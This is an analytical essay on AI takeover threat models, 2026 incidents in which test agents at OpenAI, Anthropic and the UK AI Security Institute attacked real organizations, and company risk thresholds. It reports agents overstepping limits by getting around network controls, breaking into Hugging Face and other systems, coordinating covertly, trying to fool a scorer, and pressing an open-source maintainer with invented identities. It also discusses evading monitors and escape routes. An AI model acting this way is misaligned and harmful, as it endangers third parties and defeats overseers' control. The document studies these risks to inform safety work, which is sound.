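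*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets out the chain of events that a catastrophe of this kind requires. The AI's actions must have serious effects, those effects must spread, attempts to intervene must fail, and people must then be unable to recover. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that every link needs its own evidence. The links also do not all depend on the same skill. An agent may be good at breaking into web servers but poor at persuading a government to surrender or at running an economy afterward.

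Uuk and colleagues found "weak plausibility" for most components of loss of control. They argue, correctly, that this is enough to justify continued study, but it does not show that a model able to spread like a worm could also take control of a country.

Some researchers give rogue replication a lower priority for these reasons. One argued that people had introduced replication tests mainly as a benchmark, because the ability to replicate is concrete, fairly easy to test and roughly tracks more dangerous abilities. While rogue copies struggled to keep running, companies would be deliberately deploying millions of other models, some of them on very sensitive work such as AI research. If those models were misaligned, they would start with far better opportunities than the rogue copies.

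Replication could still make other dangers worse, even if the copies never took over anything themselves. Another researcher estimated that a serious effort to slow AI development might be 20% less likely to work if powerful AIs were at large, since governments would have to restrain the rogue agents as well as the companies. The figure was a rough personal guess, but the reasoning is plausible.

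The researchers also agreed that failed tests give only limited reassurance. If a model clearly couldn't manage the security work needed to survive on its own, that would be fairly strong evidence against a threat from independent rogue copies, but no evidence against a threat from the same model inside its developer's systems, where it might have broad access and little supervision from the start.

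### Systems that people have already put in charge

An AI that people trust with infrastructure, money or research can skip most of the steps in rogue replication. It doesn't need to earn money for hardware, because its owner pays for it. It may not need to break into anything, since it already has the passwords. The weak AI defender that held off a much stronger attacker in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* had this advantage. Growing reliance on such AIs is one way a society can enter what Stix and colleagues call a state of vulnerability.

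*Takeover Not Required*, an essay by one author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses people at every intellectual task, is more likely to gain power through the work companies give it. Companies connect the best available AI to whatever makes money or saves lives. The first system powerful enough to threaten humanity will probably be the best one of its day, so it will probably already be running parts of the economy.

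Competition makes supervision hard to maintain. The essay describes two investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One has a team that examines every recommendation, while the other simply follows them. If the AI reliably outperforms human traders, the second firm can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day and earns far more. The example depends heavily on this reliability, because a single bad recommendation could ruin a firm that checks nothing. Regulators could require every firm to check, which would remove most of the competitive disadvantage of checking, but they would have to do so across borders and in every market where the extra speed is profitable.

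The essay then discusses whether people could take the controls back. After Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off power nationwide for two minutes in his honor. Critics objected to the cost and danger, and President Hoover instead led a voluntary one-minute dimming of the lights. A tribute is a poor comparison for an emergency, since people will accept far more disruption to save their lives. The essay replies that they must first agree that their lives are in danger, and that a costly shutdown gives many of them reason to dispute it.

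The paper also describes a ratchet. If a hospital used to save 100 patients a week and saves 200 with AI, removing the AI means losing 100 patients a week whom it could have saved. Returning to a standard that everyone accepted a few years earlier would look like negligence. This argument is better than the one from Edison's death because it holds even when everyone is sensible and well informed. It also implies that the same shutdown order would do more harm each year, even if the AI's abilities didn't change.

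The system in MIRI's essay has aims that conflict with human survival, but the risk described in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, doesn't require such a system. They argue that people could lose influence over the systems that run society through existing trends and incentives, without any single transformative advance in AI capabilities. If they are right, no capability threshold would mark the start of the danger. Whether the outcome would count as takeover depends partly on the definition, because people would hand over power willingly, and the loss would be against their wishes only once they wanted power back and couldn't get it.

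*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This is a weakness, because a financial crash caused by automated trading, or voters angry about losing their jobs, could interrupt the process long before it was complete. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the means to replace an AI and institutions able to change course. Someone arguing for this route has to explain how people would lose all three. MIRI's ratchet partly explains this, but only for systems whose removal would quickly cause deaths or cost a great deal of money.

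Of all the work a trusted AI system could be given, AI research would let it do the most while seizing the least. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) describes how a developer could lose control by using AI to build its next models. A misaligned system might pass its misalignment on to its more capable successors. The map assumes that a developer has deployed a highly capable AI for research, and that the AI is misaligned and inclined to scheme, meaning to pursue its own goals covertly.

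The first assumption is about deployment, and Apollo considers it consistent with what leading developers report about their own work. The third is much less certain, and it is hard to check because a scheming system would hide its intentions. The map does not assume that the AI can act flawlessly or undetected.

Such an AI would need little skill at replication, because the developer would be training and copying its successors anyway. But it would need to influence that training without its colleagues noticing. This route therefore takes "less ability" only in the sense of less ability to seize things. It may take more skill at deception than breaking into a neglected server does, and a replication score doesn't show whether an AI has that skill.

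### Stronger defenders and rivals

Wider use of AI also gives better tools to everyone who would resist a takeover, so the ability an AI needs to succeed may rise over time. In the spread formula, AI that finds and repairs flaws lowers s, and AI that monitors networks lowers T. If monitoring cut the time until removal from 14 days to six hours, R would fall by a factor of 56. Under the first version of the formula, even an agent whose attacks never failed would then have to find a suitable machine in about one of every six attempts to keep spreading.

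The last step, causing harm at scale, depends partly on how strong the AI's rivals are. Suppose rogue agents control 10,000 processors while everyone else has a million. If the rest of the world expands to ten million and the rogue agents can't expand, their share falls from about 1% to 0.1%, although their abilities haven't changed. They would also be running older models than their rivals, unless they could steal the newer ones. An AI that could have overwhelmed the institutions of 2020 might be only a criminal nuisance in a world with many stronger AIs under human control.

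The detection figures do not yet show defenders gaining an advantage over attackers. According to Kutscher, organizations discovered 52% of intrusions themselves in 2025, up from 43% in 2024, but the median intruder went unnoticed for three days longer. He thinks attackers have probably become better at evading defenses. He also says 2025 was not the year when AI directly caused breaches, so these figures mostly describe human attackers and human defenders. They could change quickly in either direction as both sides automate.

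A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum, objected that defenders have to buy their computing power, while invading agents steal theirs. The objection applies more to worms than to agents that rent their machines, and defenders' larger budgets may outweigh this disadvantage. But it is a reason not to assume that a world with ten times as much AI will be ten times as well defended, particularly where the owner of a vulnerable machine has little money or doesn't know the machine needs protection.

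More AI makes a takeover harder only if it helps the defenders. In Apollo's scenario, the systems that help build and check new models might share the misalignment they are supposed to catch, in which case deploying more of them would help the attacker. Gruetzemacher suggests using AI defenders against minor incidents and cutting off networks or computing infrastructure in more serious ones, but a government that took the more drastic step would also disable any defenders, however trustworthy, that ran on the same infrastructure.

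## What agents did inside AI companies and on the live internet

Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a test just before release comes too late to catch a misaligned AI that already has broad access inside the company. In 2026 an outside group examined this internal use at four companies. A few months later it emerged that agents in security tests at two developers and a government institute had attacked real organizations.

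### Assessing a company instead of a model

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16 could have started a rogue deployment. METR published the report in May and designed the exercise to be repeatable at intervals, whether or not a company was about to launch anything. The exercise therefore includes models that a company uses for months and never releases.

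Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed, given the safeguards). A sandbox score is evidence about means, but opportunity depends mostly on the company.

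METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. It also says that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took drastic action to gain long-term power. It put little weight on staged demonstrations of misbehavior and drew instead on incidents, some of which companies had reported to it privately.

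On opportunity, METR found that monitoring caught much bad behavior but varied in quality. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving AI and got past the monitors with modest effort. But the researcher could plan in private, while the most advanced models still do their hard thinking in text that a monitor can read. If the monitors had also read the researcher's notes, they would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same, but this holds only while their reasoning stays readable.

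METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not one that could survive a determined effort to shut it down. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. That second conclusion would change if a company dismissed its investigators, even if its models stayed the same.

The pilot's terms were weak. Any company could withdraw silently before it approved the use of its non-public information, and could redact what it had supplied. METR flagged only the redactions it judged highly relevant to its conclusions. It admits that it sometimes omitted unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central, because its work relies on good relations with the companies. A reader commented under the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs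 the evaluation. These terms probably make the published account more favorable to the companies, although they let METR publish without the companies' approval.

METR tentatively planned a repeat for late 2026 and does not appear to have published one yet. Its two autumn reviews cover only Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. METR had much better access for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, and agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes the 11-week investigation for the November review.

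### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must exploit software flaws. It ran the benchmark without the safeguards that stop released models from hacking. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Between July 10 and 13 they ran code on 41 of the production workers that handle its datasets, took full control of at least one production machine, and downloaded four private code repositories.

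OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

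Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because some of the benchmark's flaws cannot be exploited. They looked for a way to fool the automated scorer, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The attack was unnecessary because the agents had already found a way to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had done it.

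The episode does not quite fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment. OpenAI had started the agents on computing time it had allotted to them, and nothing suggests that they aimed to keep running after the test. Still, hundreds of agents spent days on a project that nobody had authorized, and OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity until July 19, almost a week after the attack ended. This does not contradict METR's spring assessment, which concerned agents hiding from an active investigation, because nobody was investigating in the second week of July.

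Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that staff had seen warning signs. In late May an internal team observed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On June 27 an alarm led responders to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. On July 5 responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline and closed the weaknesses they knew about, and cyber tests resumed on July 7. The next day, agents reached the public internet again through a different weakness.

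OpenAI's actions did little to limit the harm. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them, and so discovered who the attacker was. The attack had wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12. Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many stopped at once. The agents also showed some restraint. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

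### A connection that Anthropic didn't know about

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organizations. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had left a connection open, so Claude did not need a clever escape to get online.

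Claude used basic techniques against poorly protected systems. In the case with the most serious impact, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a company's database that held several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before the hosting site's security checks removed it. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

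A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious, apart from a fourth that had come to light in August. By then Anthropic had changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude's written reasoning kept describing the targets as simulated. It later decided it should not have taken that reasoning at face value. It now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Its pre-release tests had not detected misalignment this severe.

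Some of the evidence comes from replays, in which researchers restarted a model partway through an incident and changed what it saw. They did this with Opus 4.7, which had recognized that its target was a real company.

| What the researchers added | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 69% |
| A record showing a business several years old | About 67% |
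| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | About 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Every row used the same weights, target and network connection. A line about permission determined whether the model attacked in most replays or in none. This result may not hold for other models. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

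### The maintainer who said no

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. The institute deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Between July 25 and 28, agents in ten of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

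In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer spotted the code and refused. A member of the public, also suspicious, opened the code only in an isolated environment. AISI's security team noticed odd traffic on July 28 and stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were vigilant.

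AISI's own set-up contributed to the agent's overstepping. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. OpenAI adds that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but did not say what they could use the internet for. These mistakes don't explain all of the overstepping, because in some runs it happened even though the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly. AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

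### When a test is also a deployment

OpenAI and Anthropic both believed they had cut their agents off from the internet. AISI knew its test was connected and fairly insists that nothing escaped from its sandbox, but nobody had thought of the test as putting agents to work among the public. In all three cases, the agents had affordances that the testers had not accounted for.

Those missing affordances harm others and also make the score misleading. A percentage score on ExploitGym is supposed to measure what one agent can do alone with the tools provided. If that agent can consult hundreds of other agents, or search outside the test environment for material about the test, the score measures something else, and readers may not find out.

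A model may pose a greater hacking risk in a badly sealed test than after its release, because the testers in these incidents had removed protections that stay on for ordinary users. OpenAI says its production guardrails would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, and Anthropic says the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. Both companies made these judgments after they knew how the incidents had unfolded. A leaky test can still be safer than a real deployment in that the agent starts without customer accounts or company secrets. Anthropic ran its tests on infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data.

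### How far access and defenses explain the damage

Mythos 5 tried to spread malicious code in both Anthropic's test and AISI's. In Anthropic's test, a public site accepted the code automatically, and 15 systems ran it before any intervention. In AISI's test, a person had to approve the code and refused. The two tasks differed in other ways, and one case of each is weak evidence, but the contrast is consistent with what Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found when they added defenders to their simulated networks.

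OpenAI's case fits this pattern less well. Its monitoring raised an alarm two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the people who reviewed the activity judged that it could continue. An inventory of OpenAI's security tools would not have revealed this weakness in human review, so it is hard to add "state of defenses" to a risk assessment as one more item to score.

The damage also depended on what the agents were trying to do. With administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, they looked for information about a scorer. An intruder that wanted money or a lasting foothold could have used the same access very differently, so the modest damage is weak evidence of how much was possible. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects that the word "rogue" is an anthropomorphism that hides the real issues. The objection is reasonable for these incidents,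 because every agent was working on a task that people had set. For the same reason, none of the incidents shows an AI trying to do what the rogue replication threat model describes.

### What earlier models could not have done

These attacks depended on the model as well as its access. OpenAI's agents found and exploited previously unknown flaws, whereas the GPT-4 agents of 2023 could not reliably identify the person they were supposed to phish. In AISI's runs, Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs on the same networks.

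AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models, and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Its own results had recorded the improvement, including Mythos Preview's completion of the 32-step range in April. AISI could have taken rising scores on an isolated range as a sign that its test environments needed attention, although the scores couldn't show what would go wrong.

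Anthropic's incidents fit this argument less well. They required only basic techniques, and the last one discovered involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so earlier models may have lacked persistence more than hacking skill. AISI's totals are also ambiguous, because the five well-behaved models may have been either unable or disinclined to do these things, and zero cases in 44 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 8%.

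Wijk and colleagues report that agents working together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some of them ran experiments that put their own task at risk to get information for the rest. A test of one isolated copy may therefore understate what a thousand copies can do.

OpenAI notes that its research prototype had trained during the weeks when agents could already exchange messages and reach the internet. The model may have learned to look for such openings then, though nobody has shown this. If so, a fault in the model's surroundings in May had become a habit of the model by July, and the model would carry that habit into any later setting.

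### Two sets of percentages from AISI

In September AISI reported on GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had tested this time without any real network. Some runs included a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Astra completed such an attack without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026).

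| | Live runs, July | Simulation, September |
|---|---|---|
| What counted | Any unsanctioned action on the live internet | A completed supply-chain attack outside the assignment |
| What responded to the agent | Real websites and people | Other AI models |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 runs (3%) | 6.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 runs (21%) | No figure |
| GPT-6 Astra | No figure | 29.2% |

Figures in the same row are not comparable, and neither are Mythos 5's 21% and Astra's 29.2%. The July figures count even clumsy attempts, while the September figures count only finished attacks. The starting points also differed. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that the simulation placed Astra in hard challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be available by accident. Such runs are far more likely than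 a routine test to lead a model to attempt an attack.

The live runs were also not independent of each other. One agent left public messages and working accounts that later agents found and used, so Mythos 5's nine runs are not nine separate decisions to overstep. In the simulation, other models produced every response that Astra received. Whether an attack succeeded depended partly on how wary those models made the simulated maintainers. The real maintainer in July was wary enough to stop the attack.

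A model may also behave worse because it recognizes a simulation. When Anthropic recreated its incidents in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for the real internet, and the same caution applies to Astra.

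It is more reasonable to compare Astra with Sol inside the simulation, where Astra completed the attack four to five times as often. But in tests of realistic browsing and office work, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on LessWrong, notes that the misbehavior rate fell from 55.4% for Sol to zero for Astra in a version of ExploitGym baited to tempt the agent, but that Astra did only two to three times better in realistic work settings. The post infers that OpenAI trained away the particular behaviors it was testing for without fixing the underlying problem, and finds the results hard to explain otherwise.

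That inference may be correct, but there is another possible explanation, because finishing a supply-chain attack takes skill as well as willingness. A model that tries in 40% of runs and finishes one attempt in six would complete the attack in about 7% of runs, while a more skillful model that tries in only 32% and finishes nine attempts in ten would complete it in about 29%. The second model would be better behaved but more dangerous. Separating the two explanations would require counts of attempts as well as completed attacks.

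### What nobody has counted

Some misbehavior in tests has been measured as a rate. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports AISI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs on its cyber evaluations, and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The incidents on the live internet are harder to turn into rates. Anthropic's first disclosure involved six runs out of 141,006, or one in 23,500. Adding the fourth incident and dividing by the total from the later search gives seven in 481 million, or one in about 69 million. Neither figure measures how often Claude attacks a real target when it has instructions to hack something and a connection it shouldn't have. Calculating that more useful rate would require the number of runs in which the connection was open.

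The Hugging Face figures have the same problem. Seven hundred agents are well over half of the 1,200 that found each other, but at most a few percent of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. The agents that never found the others had no chance to join or refuse. At least one agent that did have the chance judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it, according to a passage quoted in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong posting of the investigation.

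Outsiders also see only what companies look for and choose to publish. Anthropic's first search missed a case. According to Moody, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages, and OpenAI seems to have known for months before disclosing it. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI set the dates in scope, excluded the earlier incidents in training, and limited how much raw chain of thought the investigators could quote. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their decisions about the text. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since asked for investigators to be able to search a company's training data for similar events. Such searches would supply some of the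 data needed to estimate how often these events occur.

If some incidents have not been published, the danger is greater than it looks. The published incidents may exaggerate the danger in ordinary use, because they come from tests in which people had told an agent to hack and had removed the usual filters. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. That is less reassuring because the organizations Claude broke into in the spring did not notice, and Anthropic did not know until it went looking in July.

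## What company and government thresholds say about the outside world

A company whose safety framework named only abilities would be treating a model's capacity for takeover as independent of context. McDermid and colleagues noted that conventional safety engineers would instead assess the model in its context of use.

Some thresholds in the frameworks are defined by an ability and little else. Others depend on who uses the model, what access it has, how well its targets defend themselves, or what it costs to run.

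### What the thresholds name

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on July 8, 2026, has four thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) quotes the cyberattack levels of several other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The table compares these with the replication threshold in the first version of Anthropic's policy, adopted in September 2023.

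| Threshold | Ability | Access and actors | Existing tools and defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2023, replication in the lab | 50% success overall on a list of tasks | None named | Assumes nobody tries to stop the model |
| Anthropic 2026, known types of chemical or biological weapon | Significant help in making and using them | People with basic technical training | None named |
| Anthropic 2026, novel chemical or biological weapons | Replacing scarce world-class experts | A well-funded team | Compares with a world that has only 2023's AI |
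| Anthropic 2026, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Moderate autonomy and subterfuge | AI with extensive access, on which people rely heavily | None named |
| Anthropic 2026, automated research | Replacing the company's researchers, or doubling the pace of AI progress | None named | Cost of human researchers; past pace of progress |
| OpenAI, cyber "High" | Automating whole attacks, or finding and exploiting useful flaws | None named | For whole attacks, "reasonably hardened targets" |
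| OpenAI, cyber "Critical" | Exploiting unknown flaws of every severity, or carrying out novel attacks | A model with tools and little or no human help | Hardened targets |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | "Sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks | None named | "Additional" harm, which implies a comparison |
| EU Code of Practice; California's SB 53 | Each developer sets its own levels | Each developer decides | Each developer decides |

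Anthropic's row on misaligned AI comes closest to what a safety engineer would want. Anthropic calls the column "Capability or usage threshold", and a company could cross this threshold without training a new model, by giving an existing model more access and responsibility. Anthropic expects the row to apply first to AI that major AI companies use extensively in their own work, where it could influence the training of its successors, and later to AI in governments. This is close to what Stix and colleagues call a state of vulnerability. But Anthropic doesn't say how to measure "highly relied on", so two companies that use the same model in the same way could disagree about whether they have crossed the threshold.

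The threshold for automated research depends partly on prices. One way to meet it is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. A model that could already do the work at ten times their cost would cross the threshold if cheaper computing cut that to four times, even if its abilities stayed the same.

The other way to meet the threshold is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly in large part because of automation. Anthropic defines doubling as making two years' progress at the old rate in a single year, which squares the annual growth factor. If more computing and better algorithms normally give a ninefold gain in a year, the doubled pace gives an 81-fold gain. In July Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if AI tools merely keep progress steady while other factors slow it. A shortage of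 chips could therefore keep a model below the threshold, however much the model contributed to research.

OpenAI's cyber levels depend instead on how good the targets' security is. If ordinary companies improve their defenses, the standard for "reasonably hardened" rises, and a model that once met the "High" level by carrying out whole attacks might no longer meet it. The evaluator has to decide what counts as hardened in the year of the test. AISI's April range, which had no defensive software, would hardly qualify. Its Zero Energy range had much stronger controls but no one watching the network, so evaluators could reasonably disagree about whether it qualifies.

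Meta's framework ties its thresholds most closely to conditions outside the model. One threshold, as Jackson and colleagues quote it, concerns AI that finds and exploits critical flaws in popular software "before defenders can find and patch them". If defenders start patching twice as fast, some models will drop below that threshold even though its wording hasn't changed. Another of Meta's conditions compares the cost of an automated attack with the black-market price of the same service, which can also change from month to month.

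Such wording helps only if someone rechecks the outside facts. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the "Critical" level for one new model, Astra, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments. The wording of the levels does not require OpenAI to reassess an older model when its targets become easier or harder to attack.

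### How replication dropped out

Anthropic's first policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each stricter than the one before. A model that passed the replication tests in the lab would need the third level, ASL-3. Anthropic's early guess was that ASL-4 would apply to a model that could replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely in the real world, but that focused human intervention could still stop.

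In 2023, Anthropic wrote that a model that passed its lab tests was unlikely to survive in the real world or get past even simple security measures. It wanted stronger protection mainly because thieves might misuse the model, and partly because of a small risk that later improvements would enable it to spread. The tests measured what a model could do when no human intervened, and Anthropic noted that intervention would significantly limit the risk. It therefore treated a passing score as an early warning rather than as evidence that the model could escape.

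Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced the replication threshold with a "checkpoint", as the Palisade researchers recount. A model would reach it by handling a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic would then run further tests and prepare safeguards faster, but the safeguards would not automatically take effect. Anthropic chose to measure software engineering instead of replication because it could be a precursor to both replication and automated AI research.

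Anthropic explained in the changelog that it had used replication as a trigger so that it would have some threshold while it developed a better sense of the threats. It now believed that replication abilities at the levels it had first considered did not warrant ASL-3. Anthropic's online version history (2026) includes a review of the policy's first year, which describes the original autonomy tests as "placeholder tasks".

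By July 2026 the policy no longer included the checkpoint either, and none of its four thresholds mentioned replication. The changelog describes version 3.0, from February, as a comprehensive rewrite and records no removal of a replication threshold in the four later updates. This fits the Palisade researchers' account that the rewrite dropped the threshold. The changelog gives no separate reason for the removal, but the policy does explain a broader change of method. It says Anthropic cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so it prefers to require developers to make a strong argument for safety.

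OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three "Tracked Categories", and replication is not one of them. According to the Palisade study, OpenAI moved it to a research category. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the April 2025 revision as bringing "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". A company with that aim might drop replication from its main list because it seems unlikely, because it is hard to measure, or because another category already covers the dangerous cases.

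In its 2024 decision, Anthropic called the threshold a stopgap, which is a comment on the measure. It also said that the abilities did not justify ASL-3, which is a judgment about how much harm they could do, and so at least partly about the world. But Anthropic reassessed the danger without citing any improvement in defenses or claiming that the world had become safer.

The 2026 policy also sets a threshold for AI that people already trust with sensitive work. Such AI could skip most of the steps in rogue replication.

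The timing does not support the suspicion that Anthropic dropped the replication test in 2024 because its models had begun to pass it. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, still failed nearly every attempt in Palisade's test. The suspicion is more reasonable for 2026, because Opus 4.6, which usually succeeded, came out in the same month as version 3.0. But Anthropic had stopped treating replication as an automatic trigger 16 months earlier. Restoring the 2023 threshold would add few safeguards, since it led to ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic already plans to maintain or improve because of chemical and biological weapons.

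After the change, none of the four thresholds covers a worm that spreads across household devices. Anthropic's October experiments suggest that small models may soon do this. Such a worm could run on weights that anyone can download, without holding any position of trust. Anthropic could still discuss the threat in a risk report, because the policy sets only a minimum list of threats to cover.

### Fixed and moving baselines

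Many thresholds measure marginal risk, so they depend on what a company compares its model with. In 2023 Anthropic compared its models with search engines and textbooks. It said a model's safety level might fall if defenses advanced or dangerous information became more widely available. It ruled out counting information as more available because other companies' language models provided it, reasoning that a catastrophic risk from another company's model would not make one from its own acceptable.

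In 2024 Anthropic fixed its baseline for weapons as the online resources available in 2023, to track how much risk recent models were creating. A similar note on the 2026 threshold for novel weapons gives a world with only the best AI of 2023 as an example baseline.

A moving baseline can hide a gradual increase in risk. Suppose each new generation of models makes some attack 10% more likely to succeed than the last. Each rise may look tolerable, but after five generations the chance of success is about 61% higher than at the start (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61), and only a comparison with the original baseline shows this. Jackson and colleagues make the same criticism of frameworks that compare new models with the current state of the art, because a series of small increases can make an intolerable risk seem normal.

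Even with a fixed baseline, whether a model appears to have made the world more dangerous can depend on which year's defenses are counted. The 2024 policy doesn't specify whether an attacker with a new model would face the defenses of 2023 or those of today. If defenders have since halved the attack's chance of success, counting today's defenses turns the 61% increase into a decrease of about 20%.

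In its 2024 policy, Anthropic considered defense when deciding which abilities should have thresholds. It set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explaining that there was "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". It set none for cyberattacks and promised continuing assessment instead, partly because the same skills might also help defenders. Both decisions therefore depended on judgments about the outside world as well as about the models.

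### Risk without safeguards

Governments at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit set out to define the point at which a model's risks would be severe "without appropriate mitigations". Under this wording, a company can't classify a dangerous ability as harmless because of its own safeguards. A model that can help build a weapon crosses the threshold even if a filter blocks every request about weapons, because the filter might fail or someone who steals the model might remove it.

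Anthropic made the same separation in its first policy. To determine whether the model had reached the threshold, Anthropic tested what it knew and could do, assuming that cheap further training could remove its safety features. A second set of tests, which the model had to pass before deployment, checked whether it could cause harm under realistic conditions with those features in place.

Even when a threshold sets aside the developer's safeguards, whether a model's risks are severe still depends on society's other defenses, including those of hospitals, banks, police and server owners. This is true even if the threshold's text never mentions them. A company that wants to apply the threshold consistently would have to record what state of those defenses it assumed.

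### When the obligation depends on rivals

Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI would consider releasing a model it judged to pose a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk". The change also allowed it to release "high risk" models once it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger.

Anthropic had added a comparable clause six months earlier. Under it, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic's models would then add only a small amount of risk. Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. In 2023 it had refused to count other companies' models in its favor, and had foreseen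 loosening its requirements only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

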